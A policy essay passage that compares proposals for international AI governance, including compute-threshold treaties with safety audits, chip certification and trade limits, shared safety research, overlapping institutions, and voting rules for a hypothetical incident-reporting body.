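Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would apply only to models above a certain size, whether civilian or military. The trigger would be the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- Government safety institutes would test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
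- Accredited private auditors would check whether the developer could protect the model from theft.
- Private auditors would also examine how the developer managed risk and whether its staff took safety seriously.

If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause.

Existing proposals put the lowest threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Belfield gives about 2 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The strictest proposal would have covered GPT-2, and the loosest would have started at around half of GPT-4's total.

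Any threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would no longer cover it. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal that would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, but they would instead give the safety institutes a standing mandate to do it.

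The treaty needs to settle whether training stops when the evidence is unclear. The proposal says that institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause if they determine that it does. Unclear evidence would stop training under the first test but not under the second. Researchers disagree about which is right. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, while Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. The choice would matter a great deal between rivals, since each would want unclear evidence to halt the other's training but not its own.

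Each government would also have to enforce pauses on its own companies. The institutes may be unable to examine the most sensitive parts of foreign models, so China might have to accept an American institute's word about an American model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest several independent checks, including customs records, reports from cloud computing companies, satellite images of data centers, and inspections by an international body. These checks could reveal a large secret data center, but they would be less useful for judging whether an institute had been too lenient with a company it knew well.

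Another weakness is that nobody yet knows how to test a model comprehensively. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues respond that tests would be only part of the evidence, alongside the other audits and a developer's structured argument that the risks are low enough.

The political obstacle is larger. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, so either can block it. The record of organizations in which rivals each hold a veto suggests that agreement would take a long time. Scholefield and colleagues respond that public attitudes may have to change first and that governments can prepare by requiring companies to report incidents, pass security audits and identify large buyers of computing power. This is a good but partial answer, because a government can take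 all these steps without its rival's consent, but the steps would not restrain the rival.

### Certification backed by trade limits

A treaty could put more pressure on countries that stay out. Robert Trager and co-authors, whose plan Scholefield and colleagues summarize, propose an international organization that would certify whether countries meet common AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Within each country, a company would need a license to train a model above a threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

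The plan draws on research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But the pressure depends on who is inside. Suppose a country earns 30 from AI trade with the United States and 30 from AI trade with China:

| Certified countries include | At risk if it stays out | At risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals | 60 | 0 |
| Only the United States | 30 | 30 |
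| Only China | 30 | 30 |

A country has a strong reason to join if both rivals are members. That incentive disappears if one rival is outside, because joining would mean restricting trade with that rival. Countries would then probably choose according to their existing alliances.

The reply is that the United States and China could start the system together and draw in everyone else. This would work well for third countries, but it assumes the two rivals have already solved the problem between themselves. They would also have to keep enforcing the limits against each other. If one lost its certificate, the other's companies might lose a large market and would lobby against the restriction.

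### Secure chips and an allied project

Belfield's secure chips agreement would apply narrower trade pressure by barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Members would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add records of who held it, random audits, and on-chip security features.

This design depends on fewer governments than the other designs do. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The few countries where the chip companies are based could therefore enforce the agreement even if other countries objected.

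Rivals could also check each other without seeing each other's models. In one proposal, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run fails to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing.

The pressure lasts only as long as the outsider needs imported chips. A rival that expects exclusion has a strong reason to build its own supply, and once it has one, it loses little by staying out. The agreement would also need regular updates, which a member could block if they required consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among states by consensus, and according to Wasil and colleagues, critics accuse Russia of blocking changes to its control lists.

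Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models at heavily protected sites. The costs could make sharing attractive. In 2024, Belfield projected a 2030 training run that would need 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Like the network of safety institutes, the project could make its members' models more secure but not China's, and China might speed up its work in response. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more peaceful and less adversarial than one run by a single country or a large company. That may be true for the allies, but China might see little difference between an American project and an American-led one. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases, and by then each side could have a large program it did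 not want to limit.

Belfield acknowledges that building these institutions may take years or decades. They all also depend on AI progress continuing to require huge amounts of computing power. If developers found much more efficient methods, or could spread training over many small sites, controlling chips would achieve less.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals can cooperate on research before they agree on any limits on AI. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical safety research and ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They find verification methods and shared protocols less risky than infrastructure and model testing.

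*Verification* means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used. The partners can limit the check to facts that both already know, so a good method need not reveal anything new. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors learn about a data center's security and that a partner builds a hidden flaw into the method so it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws.

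*Protocols* are written procedures for tasks such as protecting a model from theft or reporting an accident. They mostly record what experts on both sides already know. A government may still push for standards that favor its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues think governments could agree more easily on protocols that specify results instead of methods.

*Infrastructure*, which includes shared computers and software, is riskier because a partner could use the computers to train harmful systems. *Model testing* can involve secrets, especially when the tests cover biological or nuclear weapons. These differences in risk are a matter of degree, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation in either area.

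Joint research has the advantage of not needing a central organization. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017. A government can still stop its scientists from taking part, and it would lose little by doing so. Joint research also imposes no duties on companies. It is mainly useful to the other designs because a government is more likely to trust an inspection method that its own experts helped develop.

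### Several overlapping bodies

The Carnegie Endowment argues that no single organization can govern AI. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no authority above them. Separate bodies would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits of AI and address security threats. Some would admit every country and others only a few, and they could begin with voluntary texts instead of waiting for a treaty.

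Separate AI bodies, like the existing ones, would not all be exposed to one veto. But a government that disliked one body's rules could move to another or found its own. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges this risk and adds that the bodies may duplicate each other's work and leave gaps. It sees cyberspace governance as a warning of how far discord among major powers can split a field.

The remedies in the Carnegie Endowment's proposal are to agree on common principles early and to include rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to the first AI summit. Rivals have often been able to accept general principles. Such principles can keep the bodies from contradicting each other, but they can't fill a gap that exists because the rivals disagree. More than two years after publication, the proposal describes the existing bodies fairly well, including the absence of limits on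 AI development.

### One decision under four rules

Voting rules are easier to judge with a specific decision. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and how serious one must be before a country has to report it. Suppose a twelve-member body grades incidents from 1 to 5 and requires members to report anything at level 2 or above. A proposal would raise the threshold to 3, so members would report fewer incidents.

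In the first case, the United States supports the proposal and China opposes it. Seven of the other ten members vote with the United States and three with China. In the second case, the two rivals switch sides, and their supporters switch with them. In the third case, both rivals are in favor and four smaller members are against.

| Rule | US for, China against (8 to 4) | China for, US against (4 to 8) | Both for, four others against (8 to 4) |
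|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Stays at 2 | Stays at 2 | Stays at 2 |
| Two-thirds | Rises to 3 | Stays at 2 | Rises to 3 |
| Two-thirds, including both rivals | Stays at 2 | Stays at 2 | Rises to 3 |
| Standing mandate | Experts decide | Experts decide | Experts decide |

Under the plain two-thirds rule, the United States can pass the changes it wants and block the ones it opposes, so China would have little reason to join the body. If seven members usually followed China instead, the United States would have the same objection. Each rival would also judge every applicant for membership by how it was likely to vote.

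Requiring the consent of both rivals removes this problem. Unlike under consensus, the ten smaller members have no individual vetoes, so the body can act whenever the rivals and six others agree. Smaller members may resent the rivals' privilege, and the rivals can still block each other.

Under the standing mandate, a panel of experts may set the level anywhere from 2 to 4. The panel might raise it if most level 2 reports were trivial. A rival that disliked the decision could not block it with a vote, but it would probably fight over who sat on the panel. A panel with equal numbers of experts from each side would be fairer, though it too could deadlock.

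In every deadlock here the old level stays, which suits the side that wants more reporting.

A majority can relax a duty more reliably than it can impose one on a powerful member. If the members vote to raise the reporting threshold over China's objection, China receives fewer warnings but does not have to do anything new. If they vote to lower it over China's objection, China has to report more and may refuse, as Iran has refused inspectors.

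### Features the record favors and their price

The record supports different voting rules for different decisions. A majority should be able to publish a finding or start an inquiry, since the other members can do both without the accused government's help. New limits on AI development should need both rivals' consent, because neither will enforce a serious limit that it has rejected. Under these rules, new limits will come slowly, and a rival that dislikes a finding may still cooperate less.

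The OSCE's experience suggests that an AI body's routine powers, and the funding for them, should continue without renewal. However, governments will probably accept only modest powers on these terms. A fixed range, like the one for the expert panel, may reassure them, but it also limits how far the body can adapt.

Checks should begin, like ABACC's, with something both sides can count, such as the chips in declared data centers. But that count would miss chips at undeclared sites and reveal little about what a model can do.

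Members should also lose something valuable if they leave. Access to chips is the strongest candidate, but the threat of losing it would bind buyers more tightly than the countries that control the supply, and a buyer that is also a rival will try to become a supplier.
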